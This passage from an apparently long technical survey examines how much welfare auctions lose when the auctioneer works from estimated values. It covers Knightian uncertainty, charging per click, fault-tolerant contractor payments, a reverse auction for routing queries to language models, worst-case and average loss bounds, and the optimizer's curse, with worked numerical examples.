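The result for identical items assumes that each extra copy is worth no more to a bidder than the one before. The undominated reports are then exactly those that stay within the bidder's range for every copy. Each reported value is off by at most δ, so over all m copies the reports can overstate the welfare of the chosen allocation by up to mδ and understate that of the best allocation by up to mδ, for a total error of up to 2mδ.

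This can happen when one bidder values each copy at 90 or 100, another at 100 or 110, and both report 100. If the tie-break gives the first bidder every copy and the true values are 90 and 110, the loss is 20 per copy, or 2δ. Chiesa and colleagues also prove that, if the possible ranges are varied enough, no auction with finitely many possible reports can do much better when there are many bidders.

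A loss proportional to δ is small only if δ is small relative to the values. *Knightian Auctions* measures uncertainty as a percentage of the midpoint of each bidder's range. If bidders know their values to within 10%, a second-price auction of a single item guarantees about 67% of the best possible welfare. At 50% uncertainty, which *Knightian Auctions* considers realistic for goods such as a 25-year manufacturing licence, the guarantee drops to 11%. A randomised auction designed for 50% uncertainty would guarantee 56% with two bidders.

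*Knightian Robustness of Single-Parameter Domains* (Chiesa, Micali and Zhu, 2014) shows that similar results hold beyond identical items. When a bidder's value is a single number, undominated bids stay within the range the bidder considers possible, in any auction where truthful bidding would be uniquely best for a bidder sure of its value. For example, when n people use VCG to decide whether to provide a public good, the loss is at most 2nδ.

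### Packages and regret

In *Knightian Analysis of the VCG Mechanism in Unrestricted Combinatorial Auctions*, Chiesa, Micali and Zhu (2014) construct package bids that are far outside the bidder's range of possible values but are not dominated. For example, with three items there are seven packages, and a bidder might know that each is worth between $9.50 and $10.50 but report $10 for the first, $11 for the second and so on, up to $16 for all three items together.

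Each $1 step is defensible because one package could be worth $10.50 and the one before it $9.50, and a smaller step would sometimes make the bidder miss a profitable switch between them. But the steps add up, so a rival that honestly reports $15.50 for all three items loses to a bidder who values them at $10.50 at most, and welfare is at least $5 lower than it could be. Each additional item roughly doubles the number of packages and the possible loss.

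A bidder that minimises regret wouldn't submit this report, because it might pay almost $16 for items worth $9.50. Chiesa, Micali and Zhu (2014), in *Knightian Robustness from Regret Minimization*, show that reporting the midpoint of every range never causes a regret above δ, here $1. The regret-minimising report therefore can't cause a regret above δ either, so the reported value of any package the bidder wins must be within δ of its actual value. The report also can't undervalue a package in the best allocation by more than δ, after allowing for smaller packages inside it. At most min(n, m) bidders can win something in either allocation, which gives the limit of 2 min(n, m) δ. The limit is weaker if bidders randomise their reports, with roughly n² in place of min(n, m).

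The guarantee also covers bidders who first discard dominated reports and then minimise regret among the rest. *Bridging Utility Maximization and Regret Minimization* (Chiesa, Micali and Zhu, 2014) proves that the reports these bidders choose are exactly the undominated reports that minimise regret among all reports.

Few bidders are likely to report $16 for something they know is worth at most $10.50. The theorem shows only that avoiding dominated reports doesn't rule this out. The regret assumption does rule it out, but every bidder has to follow it, since one such report was enough to take all three items from the rival. Chiesa and colleagues cite experimental evidence of regret in first- and second-price auctions, which are much simpler than package auctions.

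An advertiser that can win only one slot has far fewer outcomes to rank than a bidder on packages, so there is less room for such drift. But the advertiser's uncertainty adds to the auctioneer's error. If the estimated coherences sum to one, the estimate for any slot is a weighted average of the genre bids. If each bid is also within δ of the advertiser's actual average for that genre, the estimate moves by at most δ, and the error bound rises from d to at most d + δ.

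## Charging for the observed result instead of the prediction

An auctioneer has to predict whether a user will click before it chooses which advertisement to show, but it can wait to see whether the user clicks before it charges anyone. Waiting can make truthful bidding exactly optimal again, even for a bidder that knows the prediction for its advertisement is wrong, but it can't change which advertisement was shown.

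### Charging per click

Suppose bidder i values a click at v_i, whichever slot it comes from. Varian and Harris (2014), in *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice*, call this a good approximation for Google's advertising. If the true click rate in slot j is r_ij, the slot is worth w_ij = v_i r_ij to the bidder. The platform predicts a rate r̂_ij and, if the bidder is honest, estimates the slot's value to them as q_ij = v_i r̂_ij. Suppose also that the platform's predictions for bidder i are off by the same factor f_i in every slot, so that r̂_ij = f_i r_ij. If the factor is 0.5, the platform predicts half the clicks the advertisement really gets. The factor can differ between bidders, and nobody needs to know it.

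The platform calculates the Clarke payment p_i from its estimates as usual, but instead of collecting it for showing the advertisement, it charges p_i / r̂_ij for each actual click. Since clicks arrive at the true rate, the expected payment is p_i r_ij / r̂_ij = p_i / f_i, and bidder i's expected true utility is

u_i = v_i r_ij − p_i / f_i = (q_ij − p_i) / f_i.

The bracketed term is proxy utility, which an honest report maximises. Dividing it by a positive constant doesn't change which report is best, so truthful bidding is exactly optimal in expectation. Participation holds for every click, because an honest bidder's Clarke payment is at most v_i r̂_ij, so its price per click is at most v_i.

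For example, A and B compete for one slot and both value a click at 2. A's true click rate is 0.10, but the platform predicts 0.05. B's rate is 0.06, which the platform predicts correctly. The slot is worth 0.20 to A and 0.12 to B, but the platform estimates these values at 0.10 and 0.12. B wins, and its Clarke payment of 0.10 becomes a price of 0.10/0.06, or about 1.67 per click. The table shows what happens if A instead bids 3.

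| Charge | A's bid per click | Winner | Price | A's expected gain | True welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per click | 2 | B | 1.67 per click | 0 | 0.12 |
| Per click | 3 | A | 2.40 per click | −0.04 | 0.20 |
| Per impression | 2 | B | 0.10 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Per impression | 3 | A | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

When the platform charges per impression, A profits from overbidding, and its overbid puts the advertisement that users prefer in the slot. Charging per click removes A's reason to lie, so the platform keeps choosing B and loses 0.08 of welfare each time. Accepting that loss is still reasonable for most platforms, because such lies can also reduce welfare when the platform has misjudged the rivals.

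Charging per click shifts some of the risk of prediction error to the platform. Suppose A's true click rate were 0.05 and the platform predicted 0.10. A would win and deprive B of a slot worth 0.12 to B. If the platform charged per impression, an honest A would pay 0.12 for a slot worth 0.10 to it. If the platform charged per click, A would pay 1.20 a click, or 0.06 on average, and gain 0.04. The platform would then collect only half of what B loses.

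Only better predictions can recover the lost welfare, and the usual accuracy measures are a poor guide to which errors reduce welfare. In the original example, predicting 0.059 for A loses as much welfare as predicting 0.01, because B wins either way. In *Loss functions for predicted click-through rates in auctions for online advertising*, Hummel and McAfee find that a measure of the true economic loss penalises small errors significantly and large ones only slightly more, whereas squared error barely penalises small ones.

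### When the error differs from slot to slot

*Single-Call Mechanisms* (Wilkens and Sivan, 2010) gives an example in which the allocation is optimal but the incentives are wrong. Two advertisers value a click at 1.1 and 1. Any ad gets a click 10% of the time in slot 1 and 9% of the time in slot 2, but the platform predicts 11% for slot 1. It still correctly puts the higher-value advertiser in slot 1.

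The first advertiser's Clarke payment is (0.11 − 0.09) × 1 = 0.02, or about 0.18 per click. Its expected utility is 0.10 × (1.1 − 0.18), or about 0.092. If it bids zero, it gets slot 2 for free, which is worth 0.09 × 1.1 = 0.099. Misreporting its value therefore increases its expected utility but lowers total welfare from 0.200 to 0.199.

The proof fails because f_i is now 1.1 in one slot and 1 in the other, so the advertiser can gain by moving to the slot with the smaller factor. But no lie can multiply a bidder's expected utility by more than the ratio of its largest factor to its smallest, here 1.1. Honest bidders still can't lose by participating, even when the factors differ, because the price per click can't exceed their bid.

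Varian and Harris describe a payment that needs no predicted click rates when those rates depend only on the slot. The top advertiser pays the second-highest bid for each click on its own advertisement. For each click on a lower slot, it receives the difference between that slot's bid and the next bid down. In Wilkens and Sivan's example, the first advertiser would pay 1 for each click on slot 1 and receive 1 for each click on slot 2. Its average payment is 0.10 − 0.09 = 0.01, which equals the Clarke payment under the true rates, and bidding honestly is again the better choice. *Truthful Learning Mechanisms for Multi-Slot Sponsored Search Auctions with Externalities* (Gatti, Lazaric and colleagues, 2014) uses similar payments, which depend on clicks on the advertiser's own advertisement and on all those below it. Truthfulness and participation then hold only on average over clicks.

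Wilkens and Sivan instead use a randomised method by Moshe Babaioff, Robert Kleinberg and Aleksandrs Slivkins. With a small probability γ, the platform lowers a bidder's bid at random before choosing the allocation. A bidder whose bid is unchanged pays that bid in full for each click. A bidder whose bid is lowered receives (1 − γ)/γ times its original bid for each click. These rebates make the average payment correct without using predictions, as long as the platform ranks the slots in the correct order. If γ is 1%, however, the rebate is 99 times the bid, and with ten advertisers the method guarantees only about 90% of the original allocation's welfare. Wilkens and Sivan have another method for advertisers whose value per click also varies by slot, but it assumes that the platform can find the allocation with the highest true welfare.

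Any charge based on clicks is a problem when the value of a click varies between slots, since some slots may attract curious users who click but rarely buy. Dütting, Fischer and Parkes (2016), in *Non-Truthful Position Auctions Are More Robust to Misspecification*, show that when a platform misjudges how much one slot is worth relative to another, a VCG auction may have no efficient equilibrium, even if the estimates are very close to the true values. The generalised second-price auction, in which a winner pays the next-highest bid for its slot, has an efficient equilibrium for a wider range of errors when bidders know one another's values, though they may not reach it.

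A platform could charge for purchases instead of clicks, but it usually has to rely on the advertiser to report them. *Optimized Cost Per Click in Online Advertising* (2024) finds that when sales happen on another site, a platform that charges per purchase can end up with negligible revenue because advertisers misreport. It also analyses an alternative, optimised cost per click, in which advertisers can still misreport but have an incentive to keep their conversion rates accurate.

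### When bidders supply the predictions

Per-click charging also relies on the platform making the predictions itself. If A could report its own click rate, it would claim 1. That would win it the slot and cut its price to 0.12 per click, no matter how few clicks it expected.

Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2008), in *Fault tolerant mechanism design*, solve this problem for a buyer hiring contractors who may fail. Each contractor knows its own cost and chance of success. The ordinary VCG formula would pay the winner according to the chance it reported, so everyone would exaggerate. Porter and colleagues use the observed result instead. If a completed task is worth V to the buyer, the payment starts at V on success and zero on failure. In both cases, the buyer then subtracts the best expected surplus another contractor offered.

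In their example, V is 210.

| Contractor | Cost | Chance of success | Expected surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 50% | 75 |
| 2 | 100 | 100% | 110 |
| 3 | 60 | 90% | 129 |

Contractor 3 wins. It receives 210 − 110 = 100 if it succeeds and pays 110 if it fails, and exaggerating its chance of success would not change either amount. After its cost of 60, its expected profit is 19, which is how much more surplus it offers than contractor 2. With this payment, truthful reporting and the allocation are both exactly optimal, because the auction now uses what the contractors know about themselves.

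The drawback of this result is that contractors who fail must pay a fine, which Porter and colleagues say they don't know how to avoid. The buyer can also lose money when tasks are worth more together than separately. If two tasks are worthless separately and each has only one contractor who can do it, each contractor can demand nearly the full value of the pair. Porter and colleagues prove that no auction can then guarantee all of truthfulness, efficiency, and participation by both the contractors and the buyer. An earlier version of the work, *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty* (2002), says the results also cover contractors who might fail on purpose to save the cost of trying.

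### An auction for routing queries to language models

In language-model routing, a buyer sends each query to one of several models that differ in price and ability. Most routers predict every model's performance themselves. Chen, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing*, ask the models' providers to make the predictions instead, in a reverse auction where sellers compete for the buyer's work:

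1. The buyer announces the value V of a satisfactory answer and commits to an evaluator that will accept or reject it.
2. Each provider sees the query and submits an estimated chance of acceptance, p̂, and a cost, ĉ. Its score is Vp̂ − ĉ.
3. The provider with the highest score answers the query, if that score is positive.
4. The buyer pays it V − H if the evaluator accepts the answer. If the evaluator rejects it, the provider pays H. H is the second-highest score, or zero if that score is negative.

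Suppose V is 20, and a provider with a cost of 12 expects a 90% chance of acceptance. Its score is 6. If the runner-up's score is 5, the provider receives 15 for an accepted answer and pays 5 for a rejected one. It expects to receive 13 on average, which leaves a profit of 1 after its cost.

Porter and colleagues use the same form of payment but assume that the buyer observes whether the task succeeded. An evaluator of chatbot answers can be wrong, and providers can misjudge the evaluator. Chen and colleagues therefore separate three probabilities: p, the chance that the answer really meets the user's need; h, the chance that the evaluator accepts it; and g, the provider's belief about h. A winning provider expects to earn Vg − c − H, where c is its actual cost, so it wants to win exactly when Vg − c is greater than H. Chen and colleagues call Vg − c the provider's effective surplus, and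 submitting it as the score is a weakly dominant strategy.

Only the score matters, so the buyer can't assume that the two submitted numbers are each honest. An estimate of 80% with a cost of 10 gives the same score of 6. More importantly, honesty here means honesty about the evaluator's verdict. If the evaluator favours long answers, even a perfectly informed provider will bid according to how well it writes them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that providers may tailor their models to the evaluator instead of the user.

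The truthfulness result also assumes that learning the rivals' scores would not change a provider's belief about the verdict on its own answer. This assumption can easily fail, because low scores from every rival are evidence that the query is hard. If the scores shift a provider's belief by at most δ, the provider can gain at most Vδ by misreporting. With V at 20, a shift of five percentage points allows a gain of up to 1, which is as much as the provider earned in the example.

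A lenient evaluator can cost the buyer money. The buyer's expected gain is the average of H, plus V times the winner's average p − h. If H averages 1 and the evaluator accepts winners' answers at a rate ten percentage points too high, the buyer loses 1 per query.

### How much welfare the routing auction can lose

The auction picks the provider with the highest Vg − c, when the best choice has the highest Vp − c. The loss is therefore at most V times the sum of two errors in g, one for the chosen provider and one for the best. Chen and colleagues model the chance of success as a rising function of the model's ability relative to the query's difficulty. Their bound is

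expected welfare loss ≤ 2VL(M_post + M_ante),

where L is the function's steepest slope, M_post is the root-mean-square error of the evaluator and M_ante is the largest such error among the providers' beliefs about it. Both errors are on the ability scale. If the evaluator is too lenient and providers are too pessimistic about it, or the reverse, the errors partly cancel and the larger of the two replaces their sum.

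This bound can be very loose, as their simulation shows. Five sellers compete for a task with V equal to 20, and the best two offer surpluses of 5.25 and 4.81. The function is logistic, with a maximum slope of 1/4, so the bound is 10 times the sum of the errors. Once the errors add up to 0.525, the bound equals the best seller's entire surplus, even though the top two sellers' abilities are one point apart.

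As the evaluator in the simulation became noisier, welfare fell sharply if sellers ignored its errors. If they took the errors into account, welfare stayed close to what the auction would have achieved with sellers who knew their exact chances of acceptance. Making one seller's own predictions noisier reduced welfare in both cases, but less when sellers accounted for the evaluator's errors. The simulation fixed how sellers would report, so it tested the allocation but not whether anyone could profit from lying.

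Chen and colleagues also tested the auction on RouterBench, a set of recorded answers and costs, using 11 older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. They compared it with five centralised routers by the average quality each achieved over the same range of costs. The last column adds a signal from similar past queries, weighted at 20%, to represent a provider's local knowledge.

| Benchmark | Best centralised router | Auction | Auction with local knowledge |
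|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (coding) | 77.45 | 80.48 | 82.14 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 65.65 | 67.30 | 67.52 |
| ARC-Challenge (reasoning) | 89.86 | 90.35 | 91.34 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 78.29 | 78.55 | 78.90 |
| WinoGrande (reasoning) | 79.15 | 79.40 | 81.30 |
| HellaSwag (reasoning) | 89.65 | 89.68 | 89.91 |

The auction came first on all six, but by less than half a point on four of them. It also had the smallest welfare loss when a language model helped judge the coding and mathematics answers. Chen and colleagues trained a small predictor to bid for each model instead of using real providers, so the results don't show that companies know more about their models than a central router can learn. Giving the predictors 10% of the correct label raised the WinoGrande score to 97.21, so such knowledge could be valuable if providers had it.

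The buyer's own computing time stayed at about 0.04 seconds per query as the number of models rose from 3 to 11, while one centralised router's rose from 0.12 to 0.38 seconds. But every provider sees every query, including those it doesn't win, which may be unacceptable for private prompts.

### Waiting for everyone's actual payoffs

Mezzetti (2004), in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, uses delayed payments for a different problem, in which one participant's value depends on what the others know. An oil company's value for a drilling site, for instance, may depend on a rival's survey. Earlier work had shown that no auction could be efficient in such settings when the participants' information was independent. Mezzetti noticed that these results relied on the implicit assumption that participants could not observe their payoffs before the final payments. An efficient mechanism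 exists if participants can observe what the outcome is worth to them before they make their final payments.

In a slot auction, the equivalent would be to ask advertisers what their placements actually earned and use those figures for "what the others get" in each Clarke payment. Bidder i's utility would then be the true welfare W(x) minus a term the bidder can't affect. The bidder could gain from a lie only by raising true welfare, and by no more than the welfare gap. Porter and colleagues' payment, by contrast, needs only the winner's own result, which the buyer can observe directly.

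The best total without bidder i would still be an estimate, because nobody observes what a different allocation would have earned. In the three-advertiser example, the estimated best total without B is 15.5, but A and C actually get 14, so the formula would charge B 1.5 even though it wins nothing. B could reduce its loss to 0.5 by overstating its value for slot 1 enough to bring about the true optimum, but it would do better to stay out of the auction. The reports of actual earnings may also be unreliable. An advertiser whose report affects only what the others pay has no reason to lie or to be careful.

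## Bounding the loss of true welfare

Charging for results can restore the incentive to bid honestly, but the auctioneer still chooses the allocation from its estimates. The error bound d limits how much true welfare that choice can lose. For now, we assume that every bidder is honest and that the auctioneer shows exactly K advertisements.

### The 2Kd bound

Adding and subtracting the proxy welfare of both allocations splits the welfare gap into three parts:

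W(x_W) − W(x_Q) = [W(x_W) − Q(x_W)] + [Q(x_W) − Q(x_Q)] + [Q(x_Q) − W(x_Q)].

The opening bracket is the amount by which the auctioneer underestimates the true optimum, and the closing one is the amount by which it overestimates its own choice. The middle bracket is never positive, because x_Q has the highest proxy welfare. Each allocation adds up K values that are off by at most d, so the underestimate and the overestimate are at most Kd each. Therefore

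W(x_W) − W(x_Q) ≤ 2Kd.

In the three-advertiser example, the brackets are 15 − 13 = 2, 13 − 15.5 = −2.5 and 15.5 − 14 = 1.5, which add up to the actual gap of 1. The bound is 2 × 2 × 1 = 4.

Xu and colleagues prove the version for genres, which replaces d with its limit in terms of the valuation and coherence errors:

W(x_W) − W(x_Q) ≤ 2K(e_V + e_C) v̄.

If the true and estimated coherences both sum to one, e_C/2 can replace e_C. The same argument with a single winner is behind the bound for Chen and colleagues' routing auction. *Machine Learning-powered Iterative Combinatorial Auctions* (2019) applies the argument to learned values for packages.

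No smaller bound holds given only K and d. Suppose ten advertisers compete for five slots, and all of them bid 5 on the only genre that fits the answer. In this context, any slot is worth 4 to five of them and 6 to the other five. The auctioneer estimates every value at 5, so d is 1 and all allocations tie. If the tie-breaking rule picks the five advertisers with the lower values, true welfare is 20 instead of the optimal 30. The gap of 10 equals 2Kd. With random tie-breaking, the average gap would be 5.

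If an inexact solver returns an allocation whose proxy welfare is s below the maximum, the middle bracket can be as large as s, and the bound becomes 2Kd + s. In the three-advertiser example, a solver that stopped with B in slot 1 and C in slot 2 would have s = 3, so the bound would be 7, while the actual gap would be 2.

### Tightening the bound with the estimates

The auctioneer can use its table of estimates to compute the proxy lead m, the difference between the highest and second-highest proxy welfare. If x_W and x_Q are different allocations, the middle bracket is at most −m, so the gap is at most 2Kd − m. The gap can't be negative, because no allocation can beat the true optimum. So if m is greater than 2Kd, x_Q must be the true optimum.

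The second-best allocation in the example has A in slot 1 and B in slot 2, with a proxy welfare of 14. The lead is 15.5 − 14 = 1.5, which lowers the bound from 4 to 2.5.

Comparing placements one by one gives a still better limit. When two allocations put the same advertiser in the same slot, any error in that estimate affects both equally and cancels. Every placement that differs can contribute at most 2d to the gap: d because the auctioneer overestimates the placement it chose, and d because it underestimates the alternative. The auctioneer can therefore find the largest possible gap by solving the allocation problem once more:

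1. Leave the estimates for the chosen placements unchanged.
2. Add 2d to every other estimate.
3. Find the new highest total and subtract Q(x_Q) from it.

In the example, the auctioneer keeps the estimates of 11 for A in slot 1 and 4.5 for C in slot 2, and adds 2 to the other four. The best allocation is now B in slot 1 and A in slot 2, with a total of 10 + 7 = 17. The gap is therefore at most 17 − 15.5 = 1.5. No tighter bound follows from these estimates and d, because the gap would be exactly 1.5 if the true values were 10 for A in slot 1, 3.5 for C in slot 2, 9 for B in slot 1 and 6 for A in slot 2. The true values in the example are the same except that slot 2 is worth 4 to C, so the gap is 1.

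The gap also depends on how much the errors differ from one another. If every estimate were 3 too high, d would be at least 3, but the estimated welfare of every allocation of K advertisements would rise by the same 3K, so the auctioneer would still choose the true optimum. If e_max and e_min are the highest and lowest values of q_ij − w_ij, the gap is at most K(e_max − e_min). This bound equals 2Kd only when the errors range from −d to d.

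Ge and Berry (2019), in *Quantized VCG Mechanisms for Polymatroid Environments*, find this effect in an auction of network capacity. The auctioneer divides the capacity into equal units, and bidders must round the value of each extra unit to a multiple of a fixed step. With ten units and a step of $1, rounding reduces welfare by at most $10 if all bidders round in the same direction, but by up to $20 if some round up and others round down.

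Neither way of rounding is clearly better for a bidder, since each leaves it within $10 of its best possible result whatever the other bidders do. Ge and Berry therefore suggest that the auctioneer encourage everyone to round the same way. Rounding down has the advantage that a bidder never pays more than its allocation is worth.

### When the genre bound is informative

No slot is worth more than v̄, so K advertisements are worth at most Kv̄ in total, and a bound on the loss that exceeds Kv̄ is uninformative. The genre bound reaches Kv̄ once e_V + e_C is one half.

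The bound usually becomes uninformative much sooner, because v̄ is the highest value any advertiser places on any intent. An airline might pay $50 to reach a user who is about to book a first-class ticket, even though the best slots in ordinary answers are worth about 50 cents. Suppose the winners in the true optimum are worth a fraction r of v̄ on average. The optimum is then Krv̄, and the bound limits the loss to a share 2(e_V + e_C)/r of it, regardless of the number of advertisements.

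| e_V + e_C | Winners worth 100% of v̄ | 50% | 25% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2% | 4% | 8% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 10% | 20% | 40% | No limit |
| 0.10 | 20% | 40% | 80% | No limit |
| 0.20 | 40% | 80% | No limit | No limit |
| 0.50 | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit |

In the airline case, r is 1%, so a combined error of 0.005 is enough to make the bound uninformative.

The running example also fails this test. With e_V and e_C both 0.1 and v̄ equal to 20, the genre bound is 16, but the true optimum is worth only 15. Halving the coherence error lowers the bound to 12. The same auction has a bound of 4 when the auditor knows d directly, and 1.5 after the extra solve, so most of the slack comes from calculating d from two worst-case error measures. Xu and colleagues describe their guarantees as conditional on both errors being small, which on a real platform has to mean small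 compared with what a typical winner is worth.

A bound on percentage errors avoids v̄ altogether. Suppose every estimate is between a and b times the actual value. Then

W(x_Q) ≥ Q(x_Q)/b ≥ Q(x_W)/b ≥ (a/b) W(x_W).

If all estimates are within 10% of the actual values, the auctioneer keeps at least 0.9/1.1, or about 82%, of the best possible welfare. This proportional bound suits predicted click rates, where an error multiplies the bid. It works less well when some slots are almost worthless, since estimating a one-cent slot at five cents is a fivefold error even though only four cents are at stake. In the running example, the estimates range from 83% to 112.5% of the actual values, so the auctioneer keeps at least 74% of the best possible welfare of 15 and loses at most about 3.9.

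### Average losses can be much smaller

An estimation error changes the chosen allocation only if it reverses the ranking of two allocations. A small error can do this only when the two have nearly equal true welfare, so choosing the wrong one loses little welfare. The average loss can therefore shrink faster than the errors.

*Auctions with Severely Bounded Communication* (2011) studies an auction in which the welfare loss is easy to calculate. Two bidders compete for one item, and each bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each can submit only one of k possible bids, so the auctioneer learns only a range for each value. The paper finds the ranges that give the highest average welfare. With two possible bids, one bidder should bid high if its value is above 1/3 and the other if its value is above 2/3. The bidder with the higher threshold wins unless it bids low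 and its rival bids high.

| Possible bids | Chance of choosing the wrong winner | Largest possible loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.7% | 0.33 | 0.019 |
| 4 | 7.1% | 0.14 | 0.0034 |
| 10 | 2.6% | 0.053 | 0.00046 |

An auctioneer who knew both values would achieve an average welfare of 0.67, so allowing only two possible bids loses less than 3% of it. Going from two bids to ten makes the largest loss about 6 times smaller and the average loss about 40 times smaller. The average falls so quickly because the auctioneer makes fewer mistakes and each mistake loses less welfare.

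Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, prove a related result for decisions such as choosing delivery routes from predicted travel times. The average loss is at most 2B times the average estimation error, where B is an upper bound on the size of a decision. This result requires no assumption about near-ties. In a slot auction, B is √K, and the estimation error is the square root of the sum of squared errors over the whole table. For the three advertisers, the bound is 2 × √2 × 1.80, or about 5.1, which is slightly weaker than 2Kd.

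Hu and colleagues find that the loss falls faster than the estimation error when near-ties are rare. In their simplest example, an error of θ in the fitted model produces a loss of θ²/2, so halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter. *Faster Rates for Policy Learning* (2017) also reports a loss proportional to the squared error under one version of this condition.

A platform with thousands of similar advertisers can't assume that near-ties are rare. Its losses may still be small, but it would need evidence from its own auctions to show this.

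### Full knowledge and available information

The welfare gap compares the auctioneer's choice with the true optimum, which the auctioneer could find only if it knew every w_ij. A less demanding benchmark is the allocation with the highest expected true welfare given the information the auctioneer has. Hu and colleagues use this informed benchmark because no decision-maker can be expected to act on information it doesn't have.

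A calibrated proxy attains the informed benchmark exactly. Suppose each q_ij is the expected value of w_ij given all the auctioneer's information. Expected values add up, so

Q(x) = E[W(x) | the auctioneer's information]

for every allocation x. Maximising Q is then the same as maximising expected true welfare, however large d is. As with truthful bidding, it is not enough for each estimate to be calibrated on its own.

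In the earlier example of two advertisers whose values switch between 10 and 2, a platform that can't tell the conversations apart estimates both values at 6 and achieves an average welfare of 6 instead of 10. That gap of 4 is within the bound of 2 × 1 × 4 = 8. However, the platform loses nothing compared with the informed benchmark, because no other way of allocating the slot would do better with the same information.

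The informed benchmark can be very low. A platform that ignored the text of its answers and relied on each advertiser's overall average could meet it, because the benchmark would be based on the same limited information. An auctioneer that falls short of the informed benchmark is using its information badly. The difference between the two benchmarks, 4 per auction here, is the most that further information could be worth.

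### Why the chosen allocation tends to be overestimated

The auctioneer in the running example expects a welfare of 15.5 and gets 14. Overestimates like this are common because an allocation is more likely to win when its estimates are too high.

*Calibration Matters* (Fan, Si and Zhang, 2022) gives an example with two advertisements that both have a true click rate of 0.5. A model predicts either 0.4 or 0.6 for each, independently and with equal probability, so its predictions are right on average. The platform shows the advertisement with the higher prediction. At least one prediction is 0.6 in three cases out of four, so the average prediction for the advertisement shown is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.55. The platform overestimates clicks by 10% but loses none, because the advertisements are equally good. The paper also reports that, on a large set of real advertising data, predictions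 for the selected advertisements were consistently more than 3% off without a correction for this effect.

Smith and Winkler (2006), *The Optimizer's Curse*, named the problem and showed that it arises even when every estimate is unbiased. Expected disappointment is their term for the average difference between the chosen option's estimate and its true value. The table shows their results for three options whose estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The disappointment figures come from Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, which corrected a simulation error that had made most of the original figures too low.

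| Separation between true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Disappointment is greatest when all three options are equally good and the choice can't do any harm. With 100 equally good options, it would rise to about 2.5. A blog post also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026) says that the "curse" is an overly optimistic estimate, not necessarily a bad decision, and that averaging over many decisions doesn't remove the optimism. A platform that adds up its proxy welfare over a million auctions will therefore overstate the welfare it achieved, because each auction selects for overestimates.

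Disappointment does limit the welfare gap when estimates are unbiased, meaning that repeated estimates of the same slot would average out to its actual value. The estimate for x_W is then right on average, and the estimate for x_Q is always at least as high. The average of Q(x_Q) is therefore at least W(x_W). Subtracting the average of W(x_Q) from both sides gives

average welfare gap ≤ average disappointment.

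With a separation of 1 in the table, for example, choosing by the estimates loses at most 0.54 on average.

This argument fails for calibrated estimates, which are right on average among the slots that receive the same estimate. If they are calibrated given everything the auctioneer uses, average disappointment is zero, because the estimates already account for selection. The welfare gap from the true optimum can still be large, as it was for the platform that estimated both values at 6.

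Smith and Winkler remedy this by adjusting each estimate using what is known about similar options, and adjusting less reliable estimates more. Suppose slots of a certain kind are worth 6 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. One advertiser's estimate is 10, with a standard error of 2, and another's is 9, with a standard error of 1. If values and errors follow normal distributions, the adjustment moves the 10 halfway towards the average, to 8, and the 9 a fifth of the way, to 8.4. The second advertiser now ranks higher. If these assumptions are correct, the new estimates are calibrated and the auctioneer makes the best choice its information allows.

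Fan and colleagues' correction, which has a more limited purpose, pulls all of a model's predictions towards the average by the same factor. This reduces the overestimate but leaves the order of the predictions unchanged, so if all the advertisers bid the same amount per click, the platform would still show the same advertisements.

### What the bound assumes about bids

The bounds above assume honest bids, because d measures the errors in the estimates that honest bids produce. Xu and colleagues defend this assumption partly by citing their limit on what an advertiser can gain by lying, but a small gain from lying doesn't guarantee a small loss of welfare.

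A second-price auction of a single item can lose welfare even with no estimation error. Suppose the item is worth 10 to A and 1 to B. If A bids 0 and B bids 11, B wins and pays nothing. A could win only by bidding above 11 and paying 11 for an item worth 10. Neither bidder can gain by changing its bid, yet welfare is 1 instead of 10. *Simultaneous Auctions are (almost) Efficient* (2012) notes that such losses can be arbitrarily large relative to the welfare achieved.

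Truthfulness guarantees that honest bidding is a best choice for each bidder, but other bids may be equally good. Given B's bid of 11, A does as well by bidding 0 as by bidding 10. Given A's bid of 0, B does as well by bidding 11 as by bidding 1. Approximate truthfulness allows an even wider range of bids, because a bidder might choose any report that comes within 2d of its best result.

*The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (2016) explains that economists usually exclude such outcomes by assuming that nobody bids more than an item is worth to them. This assumption needs adjusting when the auction runs on estimates, because an advertiser whose click rate the platform underestimates may have good reason to bid more than a click is worth to it. The natural equivalent is to assume that no bid raises the estimated value of a slot above its actual value.

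A large loss requires more than one dishonest bidder. Suppose only bidder i lies, and it ends up no worse off than if it had bid honestly. The lie can't reduce the sum of bidder i's actual value and the others' estimated values. Under honest bidding, that sum is at least Q(x_Q) − d, and so at least W(x_W) − (K + 1)d. After the lie, the sum exceeds true welfare by at most Kd. The welfare gap is therefore at most (2K + 1)d, only slightly more than with honest bids. In the second-price example, both bidders had to misreport to cause the loss.

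Xu and colleagues also argue that advertisers know too little when they bid to choose a useful lie. This argument is stronger, although it doesn't cover recurring errors. The bound can also allow for some dishonesty. If no advertiser's misreporting changes any estimate by more than t, each estimate is within d + t of the actual value, and the gap is at most 2K(d + t). In the running example, misreports that shift estimates by up to 0.5 would raise the bound from 4 to 6.

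More generally, the proof works for any bids if the error is defined as the difference between the actual values and the estimates the auctioneer used. *Machine Learning-powered Iterative Combinatorial Auctions* makes the same point about its bound for learned values, which holds whether or not the algorithm learned them from truthful reports. An auditor who can bound the total error can therefore bound the welfare loss without knowing how much of the error comes from dishonest bids.

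## Estimating the gap from data

The bounds on lost welfare assume that the size of the estimation errors is known. Calculating those errors requires the advertisers' true values, which the platform never sees, so an auditor has to use substitutes such as human ratings, clicks and the platform's own records.

### Comparing coherence scores with human ratings

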